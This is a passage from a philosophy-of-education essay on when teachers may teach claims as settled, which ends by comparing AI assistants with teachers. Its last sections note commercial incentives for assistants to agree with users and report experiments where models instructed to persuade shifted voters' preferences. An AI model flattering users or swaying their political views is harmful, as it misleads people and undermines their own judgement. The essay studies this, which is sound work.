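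For example, a teacher might argue that a creator best explains why the universe exists, answer the objections honestly, and convince part of the class. The teacher has not manipulated anyone. The evidence may make belief reasonable without making disbelief unreasonable.

Hand (2024), in *Tillson on religious initiation*, replies that adopting an unproven belief is different from imparting it to someone else. A religious believer takes "a step of faith" beyond the evidence, rather than remaining agnostic, because the question seems too important to set aside. This choice is very personal, though not irrational. It depends on how the believer reads ambiguous evidence, how much religious questions matter to them, and how willing they are to take things on faith. Hand thinks nobody can make such a choice for another person, so someone who imparts a religious belief replaces the other person's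 choice with manipulation or pressure.

This reply works better for religious faith than for many other open questions. A palaeontologist who thinks an asteroid killed the dinosaurs finds that explanation likely on the evidence, without taking a step of faith, and can show a student the same evidence.

Even for religion, the reply does not cover every case. Suppose a teacher explains why they believe in God, hoping to persuade the class but leaving each student free to decide. The teaching is directive because the teacher intends to persuade. But students who come to believe have made their own choice, so on Hand's account the teacher has not imparted the belief by pressure. Hand could point out that grades and compulsory attendance make it difficult to persuade students without pressuring them. That would show that directive teaching on open questions risks indoctrination, but not that it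 always indoctrinates when it succeeds.

Tillson's later work weakens his own objection. In 2023 he argued that if a body of evidence fits contrary conclusions equally well, we should be agnostic between them and were never justified in reaching either. If the evidence about God is balanced in this way, a teacher has no reasonable interpretation in favour of belief to pass on. The objection still holds when the evidence favours one side without proving it, as it may in the asteroid example.

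Short (2003), in *Faith schools and indoctrination*, doubted Hand's key assumption about how pupils perceive their teachers' authority. Short also asked whether faith schools set out to indoctrinate, whether they can do so in a secular society, and whether anyone could know that a school, rather than some other influence, was responsible. Siegel (2004), in *Faith, Knowledge and Indoctrination*, was more sympathetic and suggested "friendly amendments" to fix weaknesses in Hand's argument.

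The assumption matters because Hand makes an exception for perceived authorities. A religion teacher whom twelve-year-olds trust about God could convert them by testimony alone without indoctrinating them in Hand's sense.

Hand uses the same exception to defend religious upbringing at home. Young children reasonably believe what their parents tell them, so for a few years parents can pass on a religion without manipulation or pressure. Hand admits the beliefs may be false, but thinks holding a false belief is far less harmful than being indoctrinated, which makes beliefs resist correction. He also thinks children may benefit from sharing their family's commitments.

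Tillson, in *Autonomy, Rationality and Religious Initiation*, replies that a religion can resist correction even when children learn it from people they reasonably trust, because it is part of a comprehensive outlook that people use to decide which new information and informants to trust. Tillson quotes research reporting that large proportions of people keep their parents' religion or party, even in societies with good education. This is weak evidence about the effect of trusted testimony, because people may also keep a religion out of affection for their family or because their friends share it. But if Tillson is right, teaching a religion without manipulation can still cause the harm that Hand associates with indoctrination.

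Tillson's own reason why teachers should not teach open claims as true is that doing so would give students more confidence than the evidence justifies and close off alternatives that might be true. It applies even to a teacher who is honest and never pressures anyone. Hand, too, finds it hard to see what could justify passing on possibly false beliefs in a school, even without indoctrination. Schools can therefore have good reason to follow the rule even if the Exclusive Argument fails.

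### Teaching students how to inquire

Maughn Gregory, another critic of Hand, wants teachers to direct how students form and check their beliefs, but not what they conclude. According to Tillson, Gregory considers teaching always suspect when it aims to make students believe or disbelieve a claim. In a lesson on vaccines, a teacher who follows Gregory might require students to compare autism rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated children, look for other explanations and find out who paid for each study, without requiring a particular conclusion.

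The proposal is attractive because it seems to avoid both dangers that worry Hand. Students would learn that evidence matters, since the teacher insists on standards for using it. The teacher also would not press them to believe more than the evidence supports.

Tillson objects that this would put a heavy burden on teachers. Finding and weighing evidence well takes a lot of knowledge of the subject, so teachers cannot be experts at it in every subject. They also cannot give students expertise they lack themselves, except through carefully structured lessons in which students take a great deal on trust. If a class discussion casts doubt on Einstein's special theory of relativity, this is a reason to think the theory is too difficult for the class, not to reject it. Tillson thinks that students should learn to evaluate evidence, but that teachers would seriously mislead them by treating their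 conclusions as equal to experts' conclusions.

One possible answer is that a good procedure includes knowing when to rely on experts. A teacher could have students find out what immunologists agree on and how they came to agree, without expecting them to repeat the research. Most students who did this properly would conclude that vaccines do not cause autism. In practice, Gregory's teacher would then differ from Hand's mainly when a student followed the procedure and still rejected the conclusion. Hand's teacher would keep trying to persuade that student, while Gregory's would presumably stop.

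Procedures also involve disputed beliefs. Someone might think a mother's account of how her son changed after an injection is better evidence than a comparison of half a million children. A teacher who insists on the comparison is trying to change that person's mind about which is better evidence. Gregory's teacher therefore still needs to know which claims about method are settled enough to teach as true, and the epistemic criterion is one way of deciding.

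### Claims that are dangerous to get wrong

Tillson rejects both of Hand's arguments but defends the criterion for *momentous propositions*, which are claims that it is seriously harmful to be uninformed or misinformed about. He starts from Hand's case for compulsory religious education, which Hand (2015), in *Religious education and religious choice*, calls the "possibility-of-truth case". Hand argues that pupils should learn to make informed, rational judgements about religious claims because some of those claims may be true.

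According to Tillson, Hand relies on three features of these claims: they have enough support to deserve serious consideration, they make a practical difference to people's lives, and judging them requires skill with distinctive kinds of evidence. Tillson argues that if these features justify compulsory nondirective teaching when a claim might be true, they should justify compulsory directive teaching when a claim is certainly true. For example, if some religious claims were certainly true and the other conditions held, schools should teach them as true.

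To show why people who know such claims have a duty to share them, Tillson imagines a world in which only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A doctor tells a heavy smoker that he has lung cancer, very probably because of his smoking. The man says that nobody told him smoking causes cancer, and the doctor replies that the man never asked. Tillson thinks the people who knew about the risk were morally at fault for not telling others. Many smokers might have carried on anyway, but anyone deciding whether to smoke should be able to take the risk into account.

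This example most directly supports telling people about dangers, whereas directive teaching also involves trying to persuade them. But suppose the doctor had given the man a leaflet years earlier with arguments for and against a link between smoking and cancer, and told him to make up his own mind. Since the doctor knew the link was real, this would have been little better than saying nothing. Tillson likewise thinks that when experts know whether a momentous claim is true, it is "positively egregious" for teachers to present the arguments and let students choose.

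This defence of directive teaching does not depend on how students interpret a teacher's silence. Even if every student understood that a silent teacher wanted them to think for themselves, some would reach the wrong answer about smoking and suffer for it.

The example of the smoker also raises the question of how to teach claims that are likely but not certain. If studies had made it likely that smoking causes cancer, without yet making doubt unreasonable, a doctor should still have warned patients. Yet Hand's criterion might seem to require a teacher to leave the question open. Tillson's later version lets the teacher encourage as much confidence as the evidence supports. He adds that the less certain a claim is, the more students need to consider hedging against error.

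Hand could reply that it was already unreasonable to deny that smoking *probably* causes cancer, so a teacher could have taught this weaker claim as true. Teachers would then do much the same under either version, provided that they ask how likely a claim is and not only whether it is true.

Deciding whether a claim is momentous often requires judging whether it is true, as with the supplement in Tillson's dilemma for Clayton and Stevens. Tillson thinks that if Christianity is true, it clearly matters whether children are correctly informed about it. But he quotes the philosopher Ben Kotzee, who thinks that if God does not exist, believing in God wastes time and energy, though the waste may not be momentous.

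A claim can be important and still be open. Whether abortion is wrong matters a great deal, but if people can reasonably hold contrary views about it, no teacher knows the answer the way a doctor knows that smoking causes cancer. The argument from the smoker then gives the teacher no reason to teach either view as true.

The argument also does not cover settled questions with low stakes. Tillson says a literature teacher need not insist that students leave a lesson knowing who the villain was in a detective story, but a biology teacher should insist that they leave knowing the effects of binge drinking. Some facts matter to society without mattering much to most individuals. For example, physicists need to know that nothing can travel faster than light, but knowing this makes little difference to most other people. Tillson thinks people outside the field should still defer to the specialists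 rather than believe whatever they like.

In 2017 Tillson defended the criterion only for momentous claims. His 2023 version applies more widely, but he suggests that teachers could follow it more strictly when more is at stake. They could use low-stakes questions to let students practice weighing evidence and taking responsibility for their conclusions. The smoker's case does not rule this out, since a student who misidentifies a fictional villain will probably not be harmed.

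The boundary is less clear. Tillson argues that some claims have high stakes because many other beliefs depend on them. Much of biology and anthropology depends on evolution, for example, and someone who thinks the earth is flat cannot design a working satellite navigation system. But he also argued, against Clayton and Stevens, that we cannot tell in advance which truths will become important. If the possibility that a claim will become important were enough to make it momentous, almost every claim would qualify, and the restriction would exclude almost nothing.

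A teacher could instead ask how likely a mistake is to harm the students or the people around them, and how badly. This test covers vaccines and binge drinking but not the villain in the detective story. Evolution is a harder case, because a student who never studies biology again might reject it without much practical harm. Hand's Inclusive Argument would still apply to evolution if the argument's prediction about students were correct.

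Teachers can teach a momentous claim as true without always discussing whether it is true. Tillson thinks teachers should not ask whether the Holocaust happened if their students already know that it did, because asking the question raises doubt. But if some students have come across Holocaust denial and begun to believe it, the teacher should raise the question to correct them.

### Hand's later defence and possible exceptions

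Hand still defends the criterion. In *Revisited* (2026), an invited essay for the seventy-fifth anniversary issue of *Educational Theory*, he summarises his 2008 argument and surveys later objections to it. He concentrates on one that he calls the "value worry" and tries to show that it fails.

He has also written a chapter called *Is there a principled exception to the epistemic criterion of controversiality?* for *Teaching Controversy*, an Oxford University Press collection. A principled exception would presumably be a case where the reasons behind the criterion don't apply, not just one where following it is inconvenient. Tillson's concession about science teaching in creationist communities is only a compromise, because the reasons for teaching evolution as true still apply there.

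Whether there are such exceptions therefore depends on how we justify the criterion. If teachers should teach settled claims as true only because mistakes are harmful, the villain's identity in the detective story is a principled exception. It is not an exception if the aim is to make students rational, because the clues in the story are still evidence. The maths problem is probably not an exception on either view, since the teacher normally wants students to find the answer.

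False beliefs that comfort people are a more difficult case. Suppose a fourteen-year-old whose father has cancer believes a herbal remedy will cure him, and the class is about to study how cancer treatments work. Tillson accepts that a teacher may have reason not to challenge a belief if doing so would upset the student, though he describes this as sacrificing one duty for another. He also argues for tactfully correcting such beliefs even when they make people happy, because the student may otherwise discover the truth later in worse circumstances and may meanwhile base other beliefs on the false one. In this example, the student might also encourage the father to stop his treatment. The teacher could teach the lesson accurately without mentioning the remedy, then speak to the student alone.

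## Who judges which views are contrary to reason

Teachers cannot apply the epistemic criterion until someone has judged the evidence. A biology teacher has to decide whether rejecting evolution is contrary to reason, and a creationist colleague applying the same rule would decide differently. Defenders of the criterion therefore need to explain how strong the case for a claim must be before rejecting it counts as contrary to reason, and whose assessment of the evidence teachers should trust.

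### Three readings of the threshold

Philosophers describe settled claims in at least three ways, often without distinguishing them. A claim might count as settled when it is known to be true, when nobody who understands the evidence can reasonably deny it, or when the relevant experts agree on it. All three definitions give the same result for the claim that the earth orbits the sun, but they gave different results for Darwin's theory of evolution by natural selection in its first years.

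Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and naturalists soon divided over it. Tillson suggests that Darwin's views were already knowledge despite this division. If so, a teacher in 1860 who had followed the argument could have taught the theory as true. The question would still have been open under the other two readings, because experts disagreed about natural selection and a well-informed person could reasonably doubt it. Darwin could not explain how parents pass traits to their offspring, and physicists soon calculated that the earth was too young for such slow change.

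The readings also give different answers for the years just before Darwin published. In 1850 most naturalists believed that species were fixed, so a teacher who followed expert agreement would have taught this as true. But nobody could have known that species were fixed, because they aren't, and fossils already gave some reason to doubt it.

Knowledge is a poor test for a teacher to use, because people who are confidently mistaken also think they know. Tillson allows that some religious believers may be right for the right reasons, and so have religious knowledge. Under this test, a Christian teacher who was sure of having such knowledge could teach Christianity as true, and an equally sure Muslim colleague could teach Islam. In his later article, Tillson points out that we have no access to the truth except through our justifications for our beliefs, so asking whether a well-justified claim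 is also true doesn't help a teacher any further.

Dearden's phrase "contrary to reason" fits the second reading best, but few teachers can judge for themselves whether the evidence on vaccines has made doubt unreasonable. Tillson therefore wants expert consensus before a teacher teaches a claim as true, particularly because most teachers get their authority second-hand from experts. Consensus works best as evidence that the case for a claim is decisive, not as the definition of a decisive case. A teacher who taught in 1850 that species were fixed would have had a good excuse, but would still have presented an open question as settled.

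### Why agreement among experts counts

Someone who has worked out a long sum and checked it twice can be fairly sure of the result. Tillson argues that they can reasonably be surer if another person gets the same result independently, and surer still as more people do.

Agreement is stronger evidence when people judge independently. If two people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore 64 out of 68, or about 94 per cent. If a third equally reliable person independently agrees, the chance rises above 98 per cent. But if the others copied the first person's answer, the chance stays at 80 per cent however many of them there are.

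Tillson concedes that full independence is too strong a requirement, since climate scientists reached their agreement largely by collaborating. Scientists who share data can also share its errors, so a hundred researchers could all agree because they relied on the same faulty thermometers. But collaborators also check one another's work, which makes their agreement stronger evidence than agreement reached by copying. A teacher can learn more from the number of separate lines of evidence than from the number of scientists. For example, a mistake in the thermometer records is unlikely to recur in satellite measurements and in records of glacier retreat.

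Agreement within a profession is also weaker evidence for a belief when people join because they already hold it. Most lecturers at a seminary may believe in God, but nonbelievers seldom apply to teach there.

The usual experts may also lack evidence that other people have. Tillson notes that people in marginalised groups often know more about their own situation than the presumed authorities on it. He cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued that legislators found it easier to uphold slavery because they had not learned of its indignities. If a panel of judges and economists had heard no testimony from enslaved people, its members could all have agreed with one another and still been badly informed.

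Cam (2020), in *Directive teaching in the community of moral inquiry*, argues that a question is open or closed only for a particular group of inquirers. The question of whether the earth orbits the sun was closed for the religious authorities of Galileo's time while astronomers were still debating it. Groups do differ in what they consider settled, but their verdicts are not equally useful to a teacher. Astronomers had relevant observations, and the religious authorities had no comparable way of finding out the answer.

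### Robertson's three kinds of dispute

In their book *The Case for Contention*, Emily Robertson and Jonathan Zimmerman sort disputes by who is disagreeing. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog's post *The Epistemic Criterion* traces the classification to a 1937 lecture by the psychologist Edward Thorndike. Robertson draws four conditions from the lecture: people disagree, the parties are fairly competent, the dispute is persistent and emotional, and it concerns the public. A dispute that meets all four is *maximally controversial*. In an *expert-public disagreement*, many on one side lack the relevant competence. A disagreement solely among experts involves competent people but little public feeling.

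| Kind of dispute | Example | What the teacher should do |
|---|---|---|
| Solely among experts | How to interpret a novel | Have students study how scholars argue, then reach their own conclusions |
| Between experts and the public | Whether vaccines cause autism | Report what the experts have concluded, and teach students when and why to defer to them |
| Maximally controversial | Whether abortion is wrong | Present the competing positions without directing students to a conclusion |

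The advice comes from two reviews of the book, History News Network's *Review of "Teaching Controversial Issues in American Schools"* and Steiner's *On Teaching Controversy*. The classification is useful because it stops public anger about vaccines from counting as evidence that the medical question is open. It also gives students something they can realistically learn. Barber (2019), a philosopher who reviewed the book, thinks it improves on Hand's account because schoolchildren almost certainly cannot assess sophisticated climate models. They can, however, understand why agreement among the people who have examined the evidence most thoroughly is a strong reason to believe something.

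The epistemic criterion does not specify how much agreement is needed to settle a question. *The Epistemic Criterion* reports that Robertson calls a question controversial when the best answer has not yet satisfied "the majority of informed persons". A bare majority is much less than the consensus Tillson wants. If 60 per cent of palaeontologists accepted one explanation for an extinction but thought the rival explanation also had good evidence, a teacher who went by the majority would treat the question as settled. But Robertson also says that informed people can see good reasons for each position on an open question, and by that test the question would be open. Steiner makes a similar complaint, asking who decides how much disagreement among experts makes an issue maximally controversial.

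Zimmerman and Robertson mostly leave teachers to classify questions using their professional judgement. According to History News Network, 89 per cent of more than 600 teachers surveyed in 1967 said they lacked the competence to discuss controversial issues with students. The survey is old, but it suggests why many teachers would want to rely on published expert judgement. American teachers also risk their jobs if their employer classifies a question differently. A federal appeals court upheld an Indiana district's decision to fire a teacher who had told her class that she did not support the Iraq war. The court reasoned that a school system "hires" a teacher's speech. Zimmerman and Robertson therefore put most of their hope in school district policies that protect teachers.

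### Can moral claims be settled?

Experts can test claims about vaccines with studies, but they cannot show that stealing is wrong this way. On Hand's view, if reasonable people can dispute every moral claim, a school could only get children to accept moral standards by indoctrinating them. Hand tries to solve this problem by showing that at least some moral standards are soundly justified.

Hand starts from what the philosopher David Copp calls the *problem of sociality*, the permanent tendency of groups to fall into conflict and stop cooperating. He traces this tendency to three facts about human life. People are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, so anyone has a fair chance of winning a fight. They care less about strangers than about themselves and their families, and there is not enough of everything to satisfy everyone. Two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart could save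 both harvests by helping each other, but if neither trusts the other to return the favour, each may lose part of a crop.

Sympathy and self-interest do not reliably lead people to cooperate. Hand argues that people therefore need to *subscribe* to some common standards. Someone who subscribes to "do not steal" intends to follow it, usually does, and feels bad about breaking it. The subscription is moral if the person also wants everyone else to follow the standard and supports some punishment for those who do not. The standards that social life needs include prohibitions on killing, stealing, lying and cheating, and requirements to be fair, keep promises and help people in need.

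John White and Tillson object that this justification lacks a proper foundation. White points out that it assumes people should go on surviving, and asks what justifies that. Tillson denies that Hand has found a self-justifying moral truth from which the rest could follow. Hand replies that he never claimed to have one. He takes for granted that people have reason to pursue what they want, and argues that they also have reason to adopt moral standards. This reply is fair because someone who asks "why should I be moral?" is not usually asking why they should want to stay alive.

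White and Tillson's other objection is harder to answer. In White's example, a student agrees that society would collapse if everyone stole, but points out that it won't collapse if one person steals sweets from the newsagent. Hand says his argument gives people a reason to subscribe to the standard, not a reason to resist each particular temptation. In the shop, the student's habit of not stealing should be enough. But the student could still decide, on calm reflection, to pretend to subscribe and steal whenever it was safe.

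Hand has three answers to this. If everyone reasoned like the student, cooperation would collapse, so he thinks something must be wrong with the reasoning. Pretending for a lifetime is also hard, especially with friends and family. Most importantly, people care about others to some extent, and stealing harms others.

The answer about everyone reasoning the same way is weak. A driver can have a good reason to take a back road because everyone else is on the motorway, even though that reason would fail if everyone acted on it. Pretending is difficult, which gives most people a reason to be honest, but some people are good liars. Sympathy is the best of the three answers, but Hand himself assumes in his argument that sympathy for strangers is limited, and it may be very limited when the victim is a large supermarket chain.

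Cam doubts that any justification of common moral standards, including Hand's, is decisive. Kant thought he had decisive arguments for always keeping promises, yet philosophers still dispute them. Cam also points out that the standards have exceptions, such as when keeping a promise would cause great harm. White, Tillson and Cam all reject Hand's justification or remain unpersuaded by it. So if teachers need expert consensus before they teach a claim as true, they should not teach Hand's justification as the established explanation of why stealing is wrong.

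Disagreement about why stealing is wrong does not by itself make its wrongness an open question. Sowey and Lockrobin argue that people can agree about a standard while disagreeing about its justification. They list many reasons people give for thinking that lying is wrong, including that it weakens trust, uses the listener as a means, and corrupts the liar. They also accept that presenting a robustly justified standard as a matter of reasonable disagreement is deceptive. Hand, whom they quote, agrees that several justifications can support the same standard.

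Kantians, utilitarians and religious believers start from different premises, and all conclude that people should not cheat their neighbours for profit. Their agreement is some evidence that the conclusion is sound, somewhat as it is when several people get the same answer to a sum by different methods. The evidence would be stronger if they had not all learned as children that cheating is wrong and looked for arguments afterwards. A teacher can still reasonably teach that cheating for profit is wrong, while leaving open which explanation of why is best and what to do in hard cases.

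Tillson has proposed another way to teach morality, in which students adjust their particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. He admits that students who begin with different intuitions may end with different moral systems. Hand objects that consistent views can still be wrong. Hand gives the example of a child brought up to be appalled by masturbation, premarital sex and homosexuality, who could easily make these reactions coherent without justifying any of them.

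### Homosexuality and same-sex marriage

Hand sorts moral standards into three kinds: justified, which people have decisive reason to adopt; unjustified, which they have decisive reason not to adopt; and controversial, on which the arguments are inconclusive. According to Cam, Hand's examples of unjustified standards include the prohibition of homosexual acts.

Hand's account of morality helps explain this classification. Subscribing to a moral standard includes demanding that others obey it and supporting punishment if they do not, so Hand insists that any such standard needs a sound justification. Societies need rules against theft to keep the peace, but they do not need a rule against homosexuality to do so. If there is no other good argument for the prohibition, people should not impose it on others.

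Cam objects that only a generation or two ago, many people in Western societies thought the arguments against homosexuality were decisive. He thinks it is an open question whether modern arguments are better than those accepted in other societies, and he argues that teachers should begin by treating the matter as intellectually controversial. His objection is a good reason to re-examine the arguments, but past disagreement alone cannot keep a question open. Many educated people once thought there were good arguments for slavery, but that is no reason for teachers to present slavery as an open question.

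Whether the law should let same-sex couples marry is a separate question that depends partly on what marriage is for. Hand compares three ways of framing it for a class and prefers the *perfectionist* frame, in which the state recognises marriage in order to promote valuable kinds of intimate relationship. The class then has to consider whether same-sex relationships are as valuable as opposite-sex ones. In an *antiperfectionist* frame, the state avoids judging the value of people's relationships and considers what it owes them as free and equal citizens. The third frame is practical accommodation.

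Gregory (2014), in *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, replies that legal, political and ethics scholars disagree about which framework is right, so their arguments cannot settle how a teacher should frame the discussion. He would have students examine the disagreement themselves. But a question can have a settled answer even when scholars disagree about the framework. For example, if good arguments about the value of relationships and about equal rights both support letting same-sex couples marry, a student can reach that conclusion without choosing between them.

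Daily Nous' *Same-Sex Marriage and Philosophy Revisited* quotes an article by Spencer Case, then a doctoral student, who reported that a number of academic philosophers considered the case for same-sex marriage firmly established. He thought they were wrong. His report does not establish that philosophers had reached a consensus, and those who share a political outlook may not have reached their views independently. A teacher who wants to treat the question as settled would do better to point to the arguments themselves and to whether opponents have answered them.

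Public opinion can change without any change in the arguments, so questions that are settled in Hess's sense can tip back and forth. Saint Louis University's teaching guide *Approaches to political discussion in the classroom* gives legal sports gambling as an example of a tipping issue and interracial marriage as an example of a closed one. American opinion on interracial marriage moved from widespread opposition to broad acceptance, but the arguments for banning it were no better in 1950 than they are now, and a new campaign for a ban would not improve them. Under the epistemic criterion, a teacher in 1950 should have taught that the ban was wrong, if it was safe to do so.

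If Hand is right about homosexuality, his conclusion also applies to teachers who worked before public opinion changed. They would have had to trust their own assessment of the arguments over the law, most parents and many respected authorities. The greatest difficulty with using the criterion for moral questions is that teachers who rely on their own judgement will sometimes be confidently wrong, but if they wait for agreement, they will teach some injustices as open questions for decades.

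### One policy question: the minimum wage

Many political questions combine facts and values, so a teacher may have to apply the criterion several times in one lesson. Suppose voters in an American state are deciding whether to raise the minimum wage from $10 to $15 an hour. A teacher could divide the question as follows.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Status under the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Someone paid 10 dollars an hour who keeps the job and works the same 2,000 hours a year will earn 10,000 dollars more before tax. | Empirical | Settled |
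| Employers will cut few jobs. | Empirical | Open if informed economists reasonably disagree |
| It matters whether full-time workers can afford food and rent. | Value | Settled |
| Higher pay for many workers is worth some job losses for others. | Value | Open |
| The state should raise the minimum wage to 15 dollars. | Verdict | Open |

The teacher may mark the arithmetic right or wrong. Economists have disagreed for decades about how moderate minimum wage increases affect jobs, so the teacher should explain their evidence and why they interpret it differently. Under Tillson's version of the criterion, the teacher can also encourage students to be as confident as the research allows. For example, students could learn that a $15 minimum wage is less likely to reduce jobs in a city where most employers already pay more than that.

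Better research might not settle the verdict. Suppose economists agreed that the increase would raise the pay of 200,000 people and put 5,000 out of work. Two students could accept every fact in the lesson and still disagree. One might support the increase because the gains are much larger than the losses. The other might oppose it because the people who lose their jobs would be among the poorest, or because workers and employers should be free to agree on a lower wage.

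Even when part of a question is open, the verdict is open only if reasonable answers to that part can lead to different conclusions. Economists might disagree about how many jobs a minimum wage of 100 dollars an hour would destroy, but no reasonable estimate would make it a good policy. A lower minimum wage for women would be plainly unjust, even though its effects on employment would be uncertain.

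These examples show a problem with Hess and McAvoy's division between empirical and policy questions. TIE, a publication for international schools, reports Hess's view that policy questions are open to debate and have "multiple, competing right answers". This description fits the question of a 15-dollar minimum wage much better than the question of a lower minimum wage for women. Hess's wording also suggests that an open policy question has several right answers, but under the epistemic criterion it may have only one, which nobody has yet established.

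### Two possible errors

A teacher who misjudges the evidence can teach an open question as settled or a settled question as open. If the minimum-wage teacher told the class economists had proved that any increase destroys jobs, students would be more certain than the evidence justifies. They might dismiss later studies and regard supporters of an increase as ignorant. If the teacher had persuaded them through pressure rather than evidence, Hand would also call the teaching indoctrination.

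The opposite error, teaching a settled question as open, leaves students free to believe something false and to build further mistakes on it. A student who leaves school thinking that doctors are divided about vaccines may later refuse one for a child, or conclude that health officials who recommend them are corrupt. It also takes time from better-supported ideas, and it can harm particular students. If Hand is right about homosexuality, a gay student who has to sit through a balanced debate on whether it is immoral hears the teacher treat an unjustified accusation as a respectable opinion.

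Changing the threshold of expert agreement reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a question is settled only when every expert agrees, a single dissenting doctor can reopen the question of whether vaccines cause autism. If a bare majority is enough, teachers will present many unresolved scientific disputes as settled. The right balance depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A biology teacher in 1860 who left natural selection open did students little harm, because they could change their minds later as the evidence improved. If a teacher leaves open whether a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, a student may eat it and die before the teacher can correct the mistake.

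Teachers can reduce both risks by reporting how far experts agree instead of only calling a question open or settled. A teacher in the 1870s could have told a class that most naturalists now accepted that species had descended from common ancestors, but that many still doubted natural selection was the main cause of evolution. The teacher could also have explained what evidence might change the doubters' minds.

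## How far an AI assistant is in a teacher's position

The sixteen-year-old who asked how the government teacher voted could go home and ask an AI assistant which candidate would be better for the country. One way to decide how the assistant should answer is to compare it with the teacher:

1. Teachers should show restraint on disputed questions because of their position. Students see them as authorities, have to attend, are young, depend on them for grades and spend a year with them. Teachers also answer to parents and the public, and their job includes making students more rational.
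2. AI assistants are in the same position.
3. So AI assistants, or the companies that build them, should show the same restraint.

Restraint here means not trying to persuade people on open questions, and being careful about sharing one's own view. The second premise is only partly true, so it matters which features of a teacher's position create which duties. For example, an evening-class politics lecturer teaches adults who chose to come, and gives no grades. They may argue for a party more freely than a schoolteacher, but should still not tell the class that economists have settled a question they still disagree on.

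### Comparing the two positions

AI assistants resemble teachers most clearly in their perceived authority. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people often treat the fluent output of language models, the technology behind AI assistants, as authoritative knowledge. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that users typically expect more objectivity from a model than from a person answering the same question. Trust in an assistant can also extend to more subjects than trust in a teacher. A government teacher mostly talks about government, but the same assistant may have helped a student with chemistry, a cover letter and a rash before the student asks about the election.

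Some of a teacher's duties rest only on this trust, so they can also apply outside a classroom. In *On the Special Epistemic Obligations of the Educator*, Standley (2025) argues that educators must meet higher standards than other people in forming and checking beliefs. He quotes Dearden's view that a trusted authority has a special obligation to make as sure as possible that what they say is true, and that this trust is greater when the learners are less mature.

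The two cases differ more sharply in compulsory attendance and age. Standley draws on the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who contrasted education with ordinary conversation. Friends tell each other their beliefs as equals and feel no pressure to agree, but a school class is captive, naïve and suggestible. Most people who use an assistant are adults who can stop using it or switch to another. The argument from public reason also loses its force, because a private company does not use taxes and attendance laws to make anyone use its product.

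Children also use assistants, and an assistant often cannot tell whether a question came from a twelve-year-old or a professor. A teacher knows the age of the class and can adjust the lesson. When a school requires pupils to work with an assistant, they are a captive audience, as they are in a teacher's class.

Assistants do not normally grade their users, so an adult has no reason to fake agreement with one. If anything, a company that wants people to come back has a reason to build an assistant that agrees with them. But if universities began to use AI to mark essays, students would have a reason to express whatever views they thought the AI would mark more highly.

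A teacher's relationship with students also lasts longer and has more structure. A teacher can leave a question open in one lesson and return to it in another, or correct a misunderstanding months after it arose. People may use the same assistant for years, but it has no syllabus for them, and any answer may be the last they read on the subject. An assistant that withholds a well-supported answer so that the user can work it out may never get another chance to give it.

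Teachers answer to head teachers, parents and sometimes courts. Parents seldom see their children's conversations with an AI assistant, and no colleague observes them. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), the sociologist Daniel Karell contrasts Wikipedia's openness about how its entries are edited with the opaque development of chatbots. Weaker oversight makes the assistant less like a teacher but does not justify less restraint. A teacher whom nobody inspected would have more reason to be careful, because nobody else would catch the mistakes.

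Finally, education has aims that most requests to an assistant lack. Standley lists three: knowledge and understanding, reliable methods of inquiry, and intellectual virtues such as open-mindedness and thoroughness. Someone who asks for the voter registration deadline, for example, wants the date. Hand derives the epistemic criterion from the aim of making students rational, so his two arguments do not apply directly to a tool that people use to get answers.

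Tillson's argument about dangerous mistakes applies to AI assistants because it isn't limited to teachers. It also covers the doctor who kept quiet about smoking, and an assistant that can report the evidence is in much the same position when a smoker asks about it. The comparison with teachers therefore supports a duty to be accurate about what is settled and what is open, since that duty depends on trust and on the harm of being misinformed. It gives less support to a general duty to keep quiet about political views, which depends more on students being young, having to attend and being graded by the teacher.

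### Can an assistant be a tutor at all?

Flenady and Sparrow (2025), in *Cut the bullshit*, reject the comparison altogether. They argue that anyone who makes a claim about the world takes responsibility for it and commits to giving reasons when challenged. Only moral agents can take responsibility, and machines are not moral agents, so they cannot give testimony. When people treat a machine's output as a report about the world, a "testimony gap" opens, because it is unclear whom to hold accountable if the report is wrong.

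Flenady and Sparrow also think teaching requires tutors and students to be responsible to each other. A tutor holds students to the standards of a discipline, and students learn to question the tutor's claims. Some universities respond to AI errors by making students responsible for checking for them. Flenady and Sparrow call this perverse, since students take the course because they cannot yet judge the AI's claims.

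They also describe the output of these systems as "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for whether it is true, though they accept that bullshit can be accurate. This part of their case is weaker, because developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which connects the output to the truth in a way that a salesman's patter is not. Their point about responsibility still holds, because rewarding a machine for accuracy does not make it answerable for its mistakes.

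A textbook cannot take responsibility for its contents either, so its authors and publisher do. The company behind an assistant could take a similar role, although a textbook author has read every sentence in the book and nobody at the company has read the answer that the sixteen-year-old receives. Flenady and Sparrow's argument concerns whether an assistant deserves to be called a tutor, and it does not make the assistant less influential. A student who believes a false answer is misinformed whether or not anyone was responsible for it. If machines cannot have duties, the comparison with teachers can only show what duties companies have to their users.

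The lack of beliefs may even remove one difficulty. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued that a creationist could teach evolution reliably by passing on what scientists have found. Standley objects that this teacher would be promoting what they consider false, and that the insincerity would damage students' trust. If an assistant has no beliefs, it cannot be insincere in this way. Standley also doubts the teacher's competence, since someone who misjudged the evidence in private may also misjudge it in class. An assistant could misjudge evidence too, but people can check whether it represents each side's evidence accurately and ignores discredited sources. Standley requires only that teachers have a "good enough" character, free of serious intellectual vices, and a company could aim for a comparable standard in its assistant's behaviour.

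### Models that try to persuade

Restraint matters more if conversations with AI change people's opinions. Most experiments on this question have tested models that were instructed to persuade, and such a model is equivalent to a teacher who campaigns in class.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025) reports four experiments on national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. In the election experiments, people talked for three to five rounds with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. These conversations shifted preferences more than political advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects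 would be the same in a real campaign.

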